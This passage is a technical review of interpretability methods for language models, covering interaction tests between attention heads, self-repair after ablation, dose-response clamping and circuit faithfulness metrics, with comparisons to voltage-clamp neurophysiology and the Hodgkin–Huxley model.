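contrast = Y(both changed) − Y(A changed, B clean) − Y(A clean, B changed) + Y(both clean)

The contrast is zero if B's effect is the same before and after the change in A. In the illustrative table, the contrast is 3 − 0 − 3 + 0 = 0 for the first hypothesis and 7 + 2 − 3 + 0 = 6 for the second.

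They applied the test to GPT-2 small, with the four S-inhibition heads as A and the three name movers as B, giving twelve pairs of heads on each of three prompts. They excluded five of the 36 cases because the logit difference hardly varied or the run failed with an error. Each of the remaining 31 cases covered 256 combinations of replacement outputs.

In the median case, changing the S-inhibition head changed the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size, or about 0.007 in the logit difference. The 2.62% is a root mean square over the 256 combinations, and the largest contrast within a case was typically 17.4% of the name mover's effect. Still, for most purposes a researcher could have reused the name mover's original measurement.

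A replication on 24 new prompts, with a preregistered analysis, found a contrast of similar size. Kadu and colleagues had required the contrast to stay below 0.10 in the logit difference and below 1% of the full range over which the name mover could change the logit difference. The medians for all eight sentence templates met both limits. The 1% limit is looser than it sounds, because the full range was about six and a half times the typical effect in the first experiment.

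The replication did not settle whether the small contrast is special to this circuit. As a control, Kadu and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads with four early heads that have no known role in the task. Only 111 of 268 control contrasts rose clearly above rounding noise, compared with all 281 for the S-inhibition heads. The control heads were also in much earlier layers, so even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. The registered plan also required this comparison to succeed, so they still describe the overall result as exploratory.

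They also checked whether a formula could replace the extra runs. A cubic fitted to the single patches predicted the contrasts with a typical error of 7.45 in the logit difference, far larger than the error of 0.010 from predicting zero every time.

### Why the two results are compatible

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found interactions as large as the effects themselves, while Kadu and colleagues found almost none between two groups of heads that work closely together. Both formulas combine four terms in the same way, but the experiments vary different things. Calculating INT for a name mover involves changing the whole prompt around it, including the names available to copy. The four-point test changes one S-inhibition head and leaves the prompt clean. This second change is usually much smaller in terms of the curvature formula, which by itself would tend to give a smaller interaction.

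The two groups also hold different things fixed. The four-point test sets the name mover's output to a chosen value, which blocks the S-inhibition heads from affecting the answer by their main route, the name movers' attention. The test then measures only whether the rest of the network combines the two heads' outputs by simple addition. Kadu and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict the steering mechanism.

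A chain of two components shows the difference. Let *b* = *a* and *y* = *b*, with a clean value of 1 and a counterfactual value of 0.

| Experiment | *a* | *b* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clamp *a* and let *b* recompute | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp *a* and hold *b* clean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clamp *b* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cross-interaction uses the second row. Each clamp alone lowers *y* by 1, and both together also lower it by 1, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 2 = −1. The four-point test uses the third row instead and gives 0 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 0. Both results are correct, since the components depend on each other completely, but only because *a* feeds *b*, so *a* has no further influence once *b* is fixed.

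The chain also contains no nonlinearity. Its cross-interaction is negative because clamping *b* overwrites whatever *a* has done. The 36 negative pairings of S-inhibition heads with earlier heads could therefore come largely from heads simply working in sequence. Running the middle experiment both with the later head recomputing and with it held would help distinguish this from a more complicated dependence.

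### Non-additive effects in models of single cells

Evidence from outside language models is thinner but points the same way. Some transformers learn from measurements of gene activity in individual cells, with genes in place of words. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested whether the effects of patching single components in such models add up to the total. The measure is a residual:

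residual = total effect − sum of the single-component effects

To allow for measurement error, Kendiukhov subtracted 1.96 standard errors from the size of the residual and set any negative result to zero. The remainder was above zero in 10 of 16 comparisons across three tissues. The median ratio of this remainder to the total effect was 0.725.

The discrepancy is large, but it comes from only 16 comparisons, and Kendiukhov calls for checks on a larger scale. The ratio can also be high because the total effect is small, for example when components have opposing effects. Two components in sequence can produce a residual without any nonlinearity, as in the chain. A residual near zero would not rule out interactions, since positive and negative ones can cancel.

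The consequences for rankings looked worse. Kendiukhov calculated that 6.7% of component pairs could be ranked with confidence under the mildest assumption about bias from interactions, and 0.3% when the assumed bias was three times as large.

One proposed alternative is the Shapley value, which averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added. In simulated data, Kendiukhov found that Shapley values had a rank correlation of 0.789 with the true ranking, compared with 0.412 for single-component effects. The simulation had the theory's assumptions built in, so this result is more a consistency check than a test of the theory. Shapley values also discard some of the information from the four runs. Each part receives a value of 0.5 in both *y* = *a*·*b* and *y* = max(*a*, *b*), although losing one part breaks the first network and leaves the second unharmed.

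## When other components offset the clamp

The three name movers supply most of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name, but removing them reduces that preference only slightly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* set all three to zero, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Other components changed in ways that made up for most of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

Self-repair makes total effects misleading. Judged by the fall of 0.28, the name movers account for about 11% of the logit difference. The heads' direct contributions look very different:

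| Heads | Clean run | Name movers at zero | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

When the name movers were removed, the remaining heads replaced about 90% of their contribution, but the backup heads provided only half of that replacement. The other half came from heads that together favoured the wrong name in the clean run and slightly favoured the right one after the removal. Part of each group's increase is only rescaling, because removing the name movers also changes the divisor in the final normalisation.

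### Earlier explanations

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by removing the name movers and checking which heads then wrote the answer. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that whole attention layers compensate for one another in a 7-billion-parameter model. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They also found late MLP layers that normally lower the probability of the most likely token.

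Callum McDougall and colleagues explained one such case in detail. Negative name mover head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the score of a token that the network is about to predict if that token has already appeared in the text. They called this copy suppression. When the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the right answer, head 10.7 suppresses it less.

In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda surveyed self-repair more broadly and described two causes. The first is that removing a large output usually shrinks the divisor in the final normalisation, which increases the effect of every other component's output. The second is that a few neurons in late MLP layers counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

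These studies mostly compared an intact network with one that had lost a component. With only those two conditions, we can't tell whether another part switched on after the loss or had been responding in proportion all along.

### The nested intervention

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the single removal with a series of doses, where +1 is a component's clean value and −1 is its counterfactual value. They tested versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true or false. Every true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact, and for each model they kept only the pairs it judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They scored each run by its margin, which is the average logit of words for the right verdict minus the average logit of words for the wrong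 one.

Ahmad and colleagues worked with units smaller than a layer or a head, which they call directions. An MLP neuron, for instance, writes a fixed vector multiplied by one number that depends on the prompt, and a head's output splits into similar pieces. They chose candidate directions from the weights alone, taking those that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake", including words in other languages.

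In each model, one or two neurons reliably supported the right verdict on both true and false statements. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. Setting the core to its counterfactual value removed 53% to 57% of the margin, depending on the model.

To measure how a later direction responds, they put one intervention inside another:

1. Run a statement with the core held at dose *λ*, and record the margin.
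2. Run the partner statement with its core also held at dose *λ*, measured from its own clean value, and record the activation of the later direction.
3. Repeat the first run with the core still held, but give the later direction the activation from step 2. Record the margin again.
4. Subtract the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 1. Call the result *E*.

*E* is positive if the later direction supports the right verdict while the core is at that dose, and negative if it opposes that verdict. Steps 1 and 3 clamp the core identically, so the core's effect cancels. *E* is a total effect because everything after the later direction recomputes.

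### A straight line between two natural values

Between doses of +1 and −1, most of the measurements lay close to a straight line:

*E* = own + *γλ*

At a dose of 0, the core has the same value on both statements, so any difference in the later direction must come from information that reached it by other routes. "Own" is that information's contribution. The slope *γ* describes how the later direction depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a positive slope a relay, because it passes the core's signal on, and one with a negative slope a counterweight. They fitted one slope to each direction but allowed "own" to differ between true and false statements.

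Neuron 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen2.5 is a strong counterweight. On true statements its fitted "own" is −1.78 and its slope is −1.16:

| Dose of the core | +1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured *E* | −2.86 | −0.50 | +2.93 | +3.95 | +4.08 |
| *E* on the fitted line | −2.94 | −0.62 | +1.71 | +4.03 | +6.36 |

When the core moves from its clean to its counterfactual value, this neuron's contribution to the right verdict rises by 2.36, which offsets part of the damage, but the contribution stays negative throughout that range.

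Of the 81 directions that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Among the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed statistical significance. The ratio of counterweights to relays probably wouldn't hold for a random sample of directions, since Ahmad and colleagues selected these directions by the words they affect.

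The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran new experiments at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines' typical error was 9% of a direction's range, and they explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new results, depending on the model. This tests smoothness well but straightness only weakly. Joining the neighbouring measurements predicted the new points about four times better by the researchers' measure of misfit, and a quadratic curve did about six times better. So the responses curve a little, though adding the curvature barely changed the slopes.

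Most of the lines stop fitting the responses outside the natural range. Only ten of the 68 directions stayed on their lines past −1. Between −1 and −3, the response in the Qwen example is steeper than the line, and beyond −3 it is almost flat. An ablation that sets the value to −5 could therefore give a poor estimate of the compensation at −1.

The weights partly predict which directions will respond. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes with the weights through which each later direction reads the stream. The better the two matched, the larger the slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But the match doesn't predict the sign of the slope, and it correlated about as well with the size of a direction's effect in the clean run as with the slope. It is more useful for choosing which components to measure than for replacing the measurement.

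### Whether the opposition comes first

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the counterweights already oppose the core in the clean run, and that self-repair happens because an ablation removes this opposition, not because it recruits anything.

The near-straight lines are the main evidence against a threshold. At +0.5, the contributions had already changed about as much as the line predicted, whereas a backup that switched on only after a serious loss would have stayed flat as the dose fell from +1 and then started to rise. *Conditional Co-Ablation* offers independent support from GPT-2 small. It scaled the name movers down in four equal steps, and the average harm from removing a backup head rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold.

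A counterweight opposes the core's signal, not necessarily the right answer. One direction in Mistral has an "own" of +0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it contributes about +0.22 in the clean run. It is still a counterweight because it would contribute more if the core contributed less. Anyone looking only for components that harm the clean output would miss it.

The same responses appeared in the base versions of all four models, before instruction tuning. In tests of one strong counterweight in each of three models, the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change, and rescaling by a positive number can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one. But these tests swapped values, and a zero ablation is more likely to shrink the stream, so Rushing and Nanda's explanation may still matter for zero ablations.

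The slope also depends on which other components are left unclamped. In models with two core neurons, clamping both at a low dose changed the later directions by more than the sum of the changes from clamping each separately. When only one neuron was clamped, the other still carried part of the signal. A published slope is therefore specific to the chosen core as well as to the direction.

Repair in this task was fairly modest. One neuron in Gemma restored 17% of the margin the clamp removed on true statements and 25% on false ones, but the strongest offsetting component in Llama restored very little. In all four models the clamp still removed more than half of the margin, whereas losing the name movers had almost no visible effect. All the main results come from a single true-or-false task, so it is unclear how common such straight lines are when models write longer answers.

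### Comparison with a current–voltage curve

Plotting *E* against the dose gives a graph much like a physiologist's plot of current against voltage. At a constant conductance, the current is proportional to the driving voltage, the distance from the equilibrium potential. The law for a later direction has the same form:

*E* = *γ* × (*λ* − *λ*<sub>0</sub>), where *λ*<sub>0</sub> = −own/*γ*

The slope corresponds to the conductance, and *λ*<sub>0</sub> corresponds to the voltage at which the current reverses. For neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral, "own" is −0.393 and *γ* is −0.398, so *λ*<sub>0</sub> is about −0.99. The neuron opposes the verdict until the core has almost reached its counterfactual value.

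In a membrane, potassium channels act as counterweights to a depolarisation, and sodium channels act as relays over part of their range. The sign conventions differ, because an outward current opposes a depolarisation by rising with voltage, whereas a counterweight's line slopes downward.

A straight current–voltage line normally describes channels whose gates haven't had time to move. Over a wider range of voltages, the gates open or shut and the line bends. The lines for later directions also bend outside the natural range, but *γ* is less specific than a conductance because it includes every route from the core to the direction and from the direction to the output. A good voltage clamp, by contrast, removes the influence of the other channels.

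A head in GPT-2 small shows how an uncontrolled route can distort the curve. Ahmad and colleagues clamped name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together and measured the ten heads of the circuit in layers 10 and 11. Seven of them, all counterweights, followed the law. The response of negative name mover 11.10 fell and then rose, and a straight line explained only 41% of its variance. The name movers affect 11.10 largely through the other negative name mover, 10.7. When the researchers also clamped 10.7, a straight line explained 97%.

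### Finding backups by removing heads twice

A backup that does little in the clean run can look just like an irrelevant head. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, from July 2026, therefore measures every candidate twice:

1. Remove the candidate from the intact network and measure the size of the change in the output.
2. Remove the name movers, then remove the candidate as well. Measure the size of the further change.
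3. Subtract the first size from the second, and rank the candidates by the difference.

The measure of size covers the logits of all tokens, with more weight on those to which the clean network assigns a high probability. The procedure therefore doesn't require the right answer, but the experimenter must specify which heads to remove first. For the 141 heads left after removing the name movers, the procedure takes 283 runs over the prompts, not counting the clean run.

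In GPT-2 small, the new method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each from the intact network did so 60% of the time, and the best of the gradient-based methods the researchers ran on the intact network reached 67%. Ranking heads by how closely their activity in the intact network followed that of the name movers did almost as well as the new method, at 93%. However, the new method's top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups, and its top twenty included six.

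The ranking depended on removing the name movers first. The researchers searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these groups first gave about 40%, slightly worse than chance. Holding the normalisation divisor at its clean value raised the figure from 94% to 98%, so normalisation wasn't the cause either.

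Outside this circuit there is no agreed list of backups to check against, so the researchers tested whether heads with high scores contributed more to the repair. They measured each head's contribution by holding it at its clean output after removing the first group. The rank correlation between score and repair averaged only 0.12 across four kinds of first group. It was positive in 11 of 12 tests, so the score gives some information about repair, but it would be a poor guide to any single head.

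### Which backup heads respond

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that much of the supposed backup group hardly backs anything up. For three of the four heads that resemble name movers, clamping all the name movers changed the head's effect on the logit difference by less than 0.02. The slopes measured by Ahmad and colleagues allow a rough comparison, since a head's contribution should rise by −2*γ* as the dose goes from +1 to −1:

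| Backup head | Resembles a name mover | Rise when three name movers are clamped (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) | Rise implied by the slope when two are clamped (Ahmad and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | No | 0.596 | 0.254 |
| 10.2 | No | 0.260 | 0.168 |
| 10.6 | Yes | 0.097 | 0.024 |
| 11.9 | No | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| 9.7 | No | 0.028 | – |
| 10.1 | Yes | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| 9.0 | Yes | 0.009 | – |
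| 10.10 | Yes | −0.015 | 0.035 |

Both studies show the largest responses in heads 11.2 and 10.2, though the sizes of the responses need not match because the studies used different counterfactual prompts. Head 11.2 goes from harming task performance in the intact network (an effect of −0.36) to helping it once the name movers are removed (+0.24).

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 could not have responded to the clamp. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before 10.0, so none of these name movers can influence their outputs. Any change in the two heads' effects must come from how later parts of the network use those outputs.

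Wang and colleagues called the eight heads backups because their direct effects exceeded a threshold of 2% after the name movers were removed. That rule also includes any head that mattered just as much before the removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* requires a head's effect to grow, but mostly evaluates the eight heads as a group. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' data, heads 11.2 and 10.2 provide about 80% of the group's summed rise, so the group can respond clearly even if several of its heads don't respond.

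The two studies also measured different outputs. By the measure in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, less than 1% of any backup head's effect lies along the difference between the two names. A head could therefore score high by changing the logits of other words without changing its effect on the logit difference. One study clamped heads to zero, while the other used outputs from prompts with unrelated names. Measuring each head with both outputs and both clamp values on the same prompts would show how much each choice matters.

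The per-head results seem the better guide to the logit difference, and they suggest that the most important "backup" is outside the backup group. Clamping the name movers raised the effect of negative name mover 10.7 by 1.52, from −1.25 to +0.27, while the effects of all eight backup heads rose by a combined 1.06. Ahmad and colleagues also found by far the steepest slope in head 10.7, at −0.89.

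### Compensation between ion channels

A nerve cell can offset the loss of a current with the channels it already has or, more slowly, by making different ones. Jason MacLean and colleagues demonstrated the slower response in 2003, in neurons that control the stomach muscles of the spiny lobster. They injected the cells with RNA for a potassium channel. The potassium current grew greatly, but the cells fired much as before, because an opposing inward current had grown in proportion. When they blocked that inward current, the effect of the extra potassium channels appeared.

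They also injected RNA for a defective version of the channel that carried no current. The inward current grew again, although there was nothing to compensate for. The cells were evidently responding to the RNA or the protein, not to a change in their firing.

In 2005, Andrew Swensen and Bruce Bean compared fast and slow compensation in mouse Purkinje cells, large neurons of the cerebellum that fire in bursts. The cells kept bursting when tetrodotoxin blocked half of their sodium current. Their smaller action potentials let in less calcium, which activated less potassium current, so a current that opposes the sodium current shrank too. This compensation was immediate and required no new channels. In mice born without one type of sodium channel, the cells also had larger calcium currents, a slower form of compensation.

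A knockout animal can therefore mislead a physiologist who wants to know what the missing channel does in a normal cell. The animal's cells lack the channel, but they also differ from normal cells in everything that changed during development because of its absence. A drug applied for a few minutes avoids most of the slow changes but not the fast ones.

A transformer has only the fast kind of compensation during a forward pass, because running the network doesn't change its weights. If an experimenter repeats the same clamp on the same prompt, the later components respond in the same way, apart from rounding. Their response is a fixed function of the clamp value, so the experimenter can map it by clamping at a series of values. The map may differ for other prompts or when other components are clamped too. Retraining a network after removing a head would be closer to a knockout, since the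 weights could then adapt to its absence.

### Telling a masked effect from a small one

Suppose removing a head barely changes the logit difference. If the head acts at the last token position, the experimenter can first measure its direct effect. If the direct effect is much larger than the total effect, as with the name movers, later components are offsetting the removal. If both effects are small, the head may still act through other components in ways that cancel out.

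The next experiment removes the head again while holding some later components at their clean outputs. If the logit difference falls further than it did when only the head was removed, those components were offsetting the damage. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, holding the eight backup heads at their clean outputs after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding random groups of eight lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so a single random group is not an adequate control.

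A large further fall doesn't show that the held components are backups in the usual sense. A negative name mover held at its clean output keeps suppressing "Mary" at full strength after the name movers have stopped promoting that name. Another group of eight heads, chosen because their activity rose and fell with that of the name movers, gave a further fall of 1.97. But removing that group along with the name movers matched the effect of removing the known backups less closely than removing the group chosen by conditional co-ablation did.

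The experimenter also has to avoid holding the components through which the head normally works. An S-inhibition head affects the answer mainly by steering the name movers, so holding the name movers would hide its effect. For such a head, it is better to hold the later components one group at a time and leave the suspected main route free.

A series of doses can then show how the offset arises. If a later component's contribution rises steadily as the head moves from +1 to −1, the component was already opposing the head's signal. If the contribution stays flat and then jumps, the component behaves more like a reserve. The experimenter should also remove the head together with the suspected backups, because a joint effect much larger than the sum of the separate effects is another sign of masking.

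Many components may each compensate by an amount too small to notice alone, so these tests should include large groups as well as single heads. If the effect stays small in all these tests, including with the normalisation held at its clean value, the experimenter can reasonably conclude that the head contributes little on these prompts.

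## Testing the isolated parts in the free-running system

A clamp measures the parts of a system under conditions that do not occur when the system runs freely. Hodgkin and Huxley addressed this problem in the last of their 1952 papers. They fitted equations for the conductances to voltage-clamp records alone, then let the voltage in the equations change freely and calculated what an unclamped fibre should do. The predicted action potential was close to the real one.

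### The calculated action potential

In the clamp records, the potassium conductance rises with a delay after a depolarising step but starts to fall as soon as the voltage returns to rest. The equations had to reproduce both features, so Hodgkin and Huxley made the conductance proportional to the fourth power of the gating variable *n*. If *n* rises from 0 towards 1, it reaches 0.39 after half a time constant, but *n*⁴ is only 0.02, so the conductance has barely begun to rise. If *n* falls from 1 towards 0, *n*⁴ drops to 0.14 in the same time, so the conductance has already lost 86% of its value.

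Hodgkin and Huxley used the clamp records to estimate how quickly the potassium gates open and close at each voltage, then pooled the estimates from several fibres and drew simple curves through them. They treated the sodium conductance in the same way, using *m*³*h*. As a first check, they calculated the total current under the clamp, which matched the records well except that the calculated potassium current started to rise slightly too soon.

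Then they set the applied current to zero and calculated the voltage step by step. An action potential travelling along the fibre was harder to calculate because they had to guess its speed first. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage went towards plus or minus infinity, and only the right speed brought it back to rest. According to the textbook chapter *The Hodgkin–Huxley Model of the Action Potential*, the work took three weeks on a hand-operated calculator.

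| Behaviour | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Depolarisation needed to trigger an action potential | about 6 mV | about 8 mV |
| Conduction speed at 18.5 °C | 18.8 m/s | 21.2 m/s |
| Peak conductance of the membrane | 31 to 53 mS/cm² | about 40 mS/cm² |

The speed also depends on the fibre's radius, internal resistance and membrane capacity, but Hodgkin and Huxley had measured these on the same fibre and did not adjust them. The threshold comparison uses the lowest voltage the membrane reached just after a barely sufficient shock. The textbook compares the sizes of the shocks, which gives a wider gap, about 6 mV against 10 mV.

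The equations also reproduced behaviour that looks unlike an ordinary action potential. A squid fibre often fires when an experimenter stops a current that has been making the inside more negative. In the calculation, the negative voltage closes potassium channels and removes sodium inactivation, and both effects outlast the applied current. The net current is therefore inward when the voltage returns to its resting value.

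Some of the model's results were wrong. The calculated action potentials had peaks that were too sharp and a small hump in the falling phase. Hodgkin and Huxley attributed the sharp peaks to the potassium conductance, which rose too early in their equations. A fifth or sixth power of *n* might have fitted the delay better, but they hadn't thought the improvement worth the extra complication. The model also exchanged too much potassium across the membrane during each impulse, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

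Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that equations of a very different form could probably have described the clamp records and predicted the action potential equally well. Their own equations treat the opening (*m*) and inactivation (*h*) of sodium channels as independent processes, each with its own dependence on voltage. According to the textbook, experiments in the 1970s confirmed that the two are coupled, and inactivation now appears not to depend on voltage directly. Because the model predicted the free-running fibre well despite its wrong account of the gates, its success supports the measured relation between voltage and conductance much more strongly than it supports any particular mechanism.

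### Adding a modelled current to a living cell

The dynamic clamp, which two groups introduced independently in 1993, tests a model of one conductance inside a living cell. Despite its name, it leaves the voltage free. A computer repeats this loop thousands of times a second:

1. Read the membrane potential.
2. Update the modelled channel's gating variables, and so its conductance, for that voltage.
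3. Multiply the conductance by the driving voltage to get the current that the channel would carry.
4. Pass that current through the electrode.

Suppose the computer imitates a constant potassium conductance of 10 nS with an equilibrium potential of −77 mV. At −67 mV, the computer draws 0.1 nA out of the cell. If the cell fires and reaches +23 mV, the computer draws 1 nA. The cell's voltage controls the artificial current, which in turn changes the voltage, as with a real channel. Injecting a recorded current instead would lose this feedback.

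A physiologist can block one kind of channel with a drug and then inject the current that a model of those channels predicts. If normal firing returns, the model has captured what those channels contribute to firing under those conditions. Reversing the sign of the injected current subtracts the modelled conductance instead of adding it.

However, the substitute is only electrical. The current enters at the electrode, so little of it may reach distant dendrites. An artificial calcium current also brings in no calcium, so it can't open the potassium channels that calcium normally activates. If the substitute fails to restore firing, either limit could be the cause, rather than a bad model.

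### Running the proposed circuit alone

To test a circuit in a network, researchers usually leave the proposed circuit running and clamp everything else. They call the fraction of the behaviour that survives the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything clamped) / (intact network − everything clamped)

Each term is an average over prompts, usually of the logit difference. A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well on average as the intact network, and 0 means it does no better than a network with every candidate component clamped.

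A circuit can pass this test even if the network doesn't need it. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, therefore also clamp the circuit and leave the rest running. They call this score "kill":

kill = (intact network − circuit clamped) / (intact network − everything clamped)

Arora and colleagues report 1 minus this fraction and call it completeness, so a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0. The about 200 neurons they chose for subject–verb agreement passed both tests on 40 pairs of prompts they had not used to make that choice.

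Faithfulness and kill are most useful together because the difference between them is the interaction between the circuit and the rest of the network, as a fraction of the effect of clamping everything. If the effects of the two groups simply added, the scores would be equal. The 26 heads that handle indirect objects in GPT-2 small have a kill score of 129%, the misleading figure from the 144-head experiment, but a faithfulness of only 61%, which is the share of the behaviour they support on their own.

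Backups have the opposite effect on the scores. If the output is max(*a*, *b*) and the proposed circuit contains only *a*, its faithfulness is 1 but its kill is 0, because *b* still produces the output when *a* is removed. A stricter test of completeness, which *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) traces to Wang and colleagues, removes the same components from both the circuit and the full network and compares the outputs. Here, removing *a* leaves the circuit with an output of 0 and the network with an output of 1. If a circuit is complete, the two outputs should match whichever group of its components is removed, but an experimenter can test only a sample of the groups.

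A large kill may also come from damage to parts that the network uses for everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues check this by clamping the same heads on other tasks:

net = kill on the target task − average kill on the other tasks

They cap the first term at 1 and count improvements on other tasks as zero, so that neither can hide collateral damage.

They also changed how they search for a circuit. When they scored heads in the ordinary way, the name movers scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74. When they averaged over tests that held various downstream heads at their clean values, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Their search program, JuntaLearner, clamps sets of heads in this way and gradually learns which sets do the most damage, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. Across five tasks and three models of up to 8 billion parameters, it found circuits with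 better kill and net scores than the faster gradient-based methods did.

### Cancelling effects behind a good score

A faithful circuit can leave out important components if their effects cancel. If one component adds 2 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2, a circuit without either still gives the same logit difference as the full model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) warns that faithful circuits can lack components that inhibit performance, and selects connections by the absolute size of their effect to make this less likely.

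Interactions can cancel too, and these are harder to find. Take a network with the output

*y* = *a* + *ab* − *ac*

and a proposed circuit that contains only *a*. All three components are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt.

| Condition | *a* | *b* | *c* | Full network | Prediction from *a* alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
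| Clean prompt with *a* clamped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New prompt that changes only *b* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New prompt that changes only *c* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

*Illustrative values.*

The circuit gives the wrong answer when a prompt changes *b* without changing *c*, even though it has a faithfulness of 1 and a kill of 1 and passes the stricter completeness test. The standard tests miss this error because the interactions of *a* with *b* and with *c* are equal and opposite, and they all clamp *b* and *c* together or leave both alone. Clamping *b* by itself would reveal the error.

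Averaging over prompts can hide errors in the same way. Faithfulness on a single prompt can exceed 1 or fall below 0, so a circuit that scores 1.8 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the other half has an unweighted average of 1. Experimenters should report the spread of errors as well as the average. Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that the indirect-object circuit can fail systematically on some ordinary inputs.

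### Replacing a component by its description

Running a circuit alone tests which components matter but does not explain what they do. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a proposed explanation. The experimenter replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt that matches the original in every way relevant under the explanation. If the explanation is right, the replacement should not hurt performance. A full test applies the same rule to the component's inputs, then to the inputs of those inputs, and so on back to the start of the network.

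S-inhibition heads pass on both the position and the identity of the repeated name, so causal scrubbing should count against a hypothesis that one of these heads signals only position. Under that hypothesis, replacing the head's output on the prompt about Mary and John with its output on a prompt about Anna and Paul should not change the logit difference, provided that the repeated name is in the same place. Because the replacement also changes the identity signal, it should lower the logit difference. Like faithfulness, though, causal scrubbing can miss errors that cancel in the average.

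A more demanding test replaces the real component with a new mechanism and runs the whole network, much as the dynamic clamp puts a modelled channel into a cell. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their cross-layer transcoder and let attention run normally. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removed many easy cases. The largest transcoder, with 10 million features, gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Small errors also build up, because each layer of the substitute receives the errors of the layers before it.

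The attribution graphs come from the error-corrected version of the substitute. That version matches the original by construction, so only the intervention tests count as evidence for the graphs. Larger transcoders matched the original's next token more often, but their responses to interventions were, if anything, less accurate, especially in size. Matching the output more often therefore did not make them better imitations of the mechanism.

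### How much circuits and scores vary

A faithfulness score depends on at least six choices, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024):

- the size of the components, such as heads or single neurons
- whether to clamp whole components or only connections between them
- the clamp value
- the token positions
- whether to damage the clean run or repair the counterfactual one
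- whether to clamp the circuit or everything outside it

No two of the earlier studies it compares made all of these choices the same way, so two published scores for the same circuit may come from experiments with different designs.

Whether a test isolates components or connections can greatly affect its result. Some methods find a circuit made of particular connections but test it with all of its components' outgoing connections intact. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because the test included many connections outside the circuit.

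Circuits also change with the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured exact effects in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and found that they varied widely between prompts. They also drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and used each one to search for a circuit. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. Resampling, rephrasing the prompts and changing the search settings all gave substantially different circuits.

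Part of this instability comes from the search method. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) changed how a common gradient-based method weights its measurements. Circuits from separate samples of 1,000 prompts then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more. But rewording the prompts still changed the circuits substantially. In GPT-2 small, circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups that depended on the sentence template and shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues conclude that a single complete circuit for a task may not exist.

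Bayat Makou and colleagues give a reason to doubt that conclusion. They extracted 75 circuits from five models performing one simple task, copying the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the same sequence. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, yet a circuit found with one group of tokens worked about as well on the others. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The same tests can detect a difference, and did so in small transformers trained to use two separate rules.

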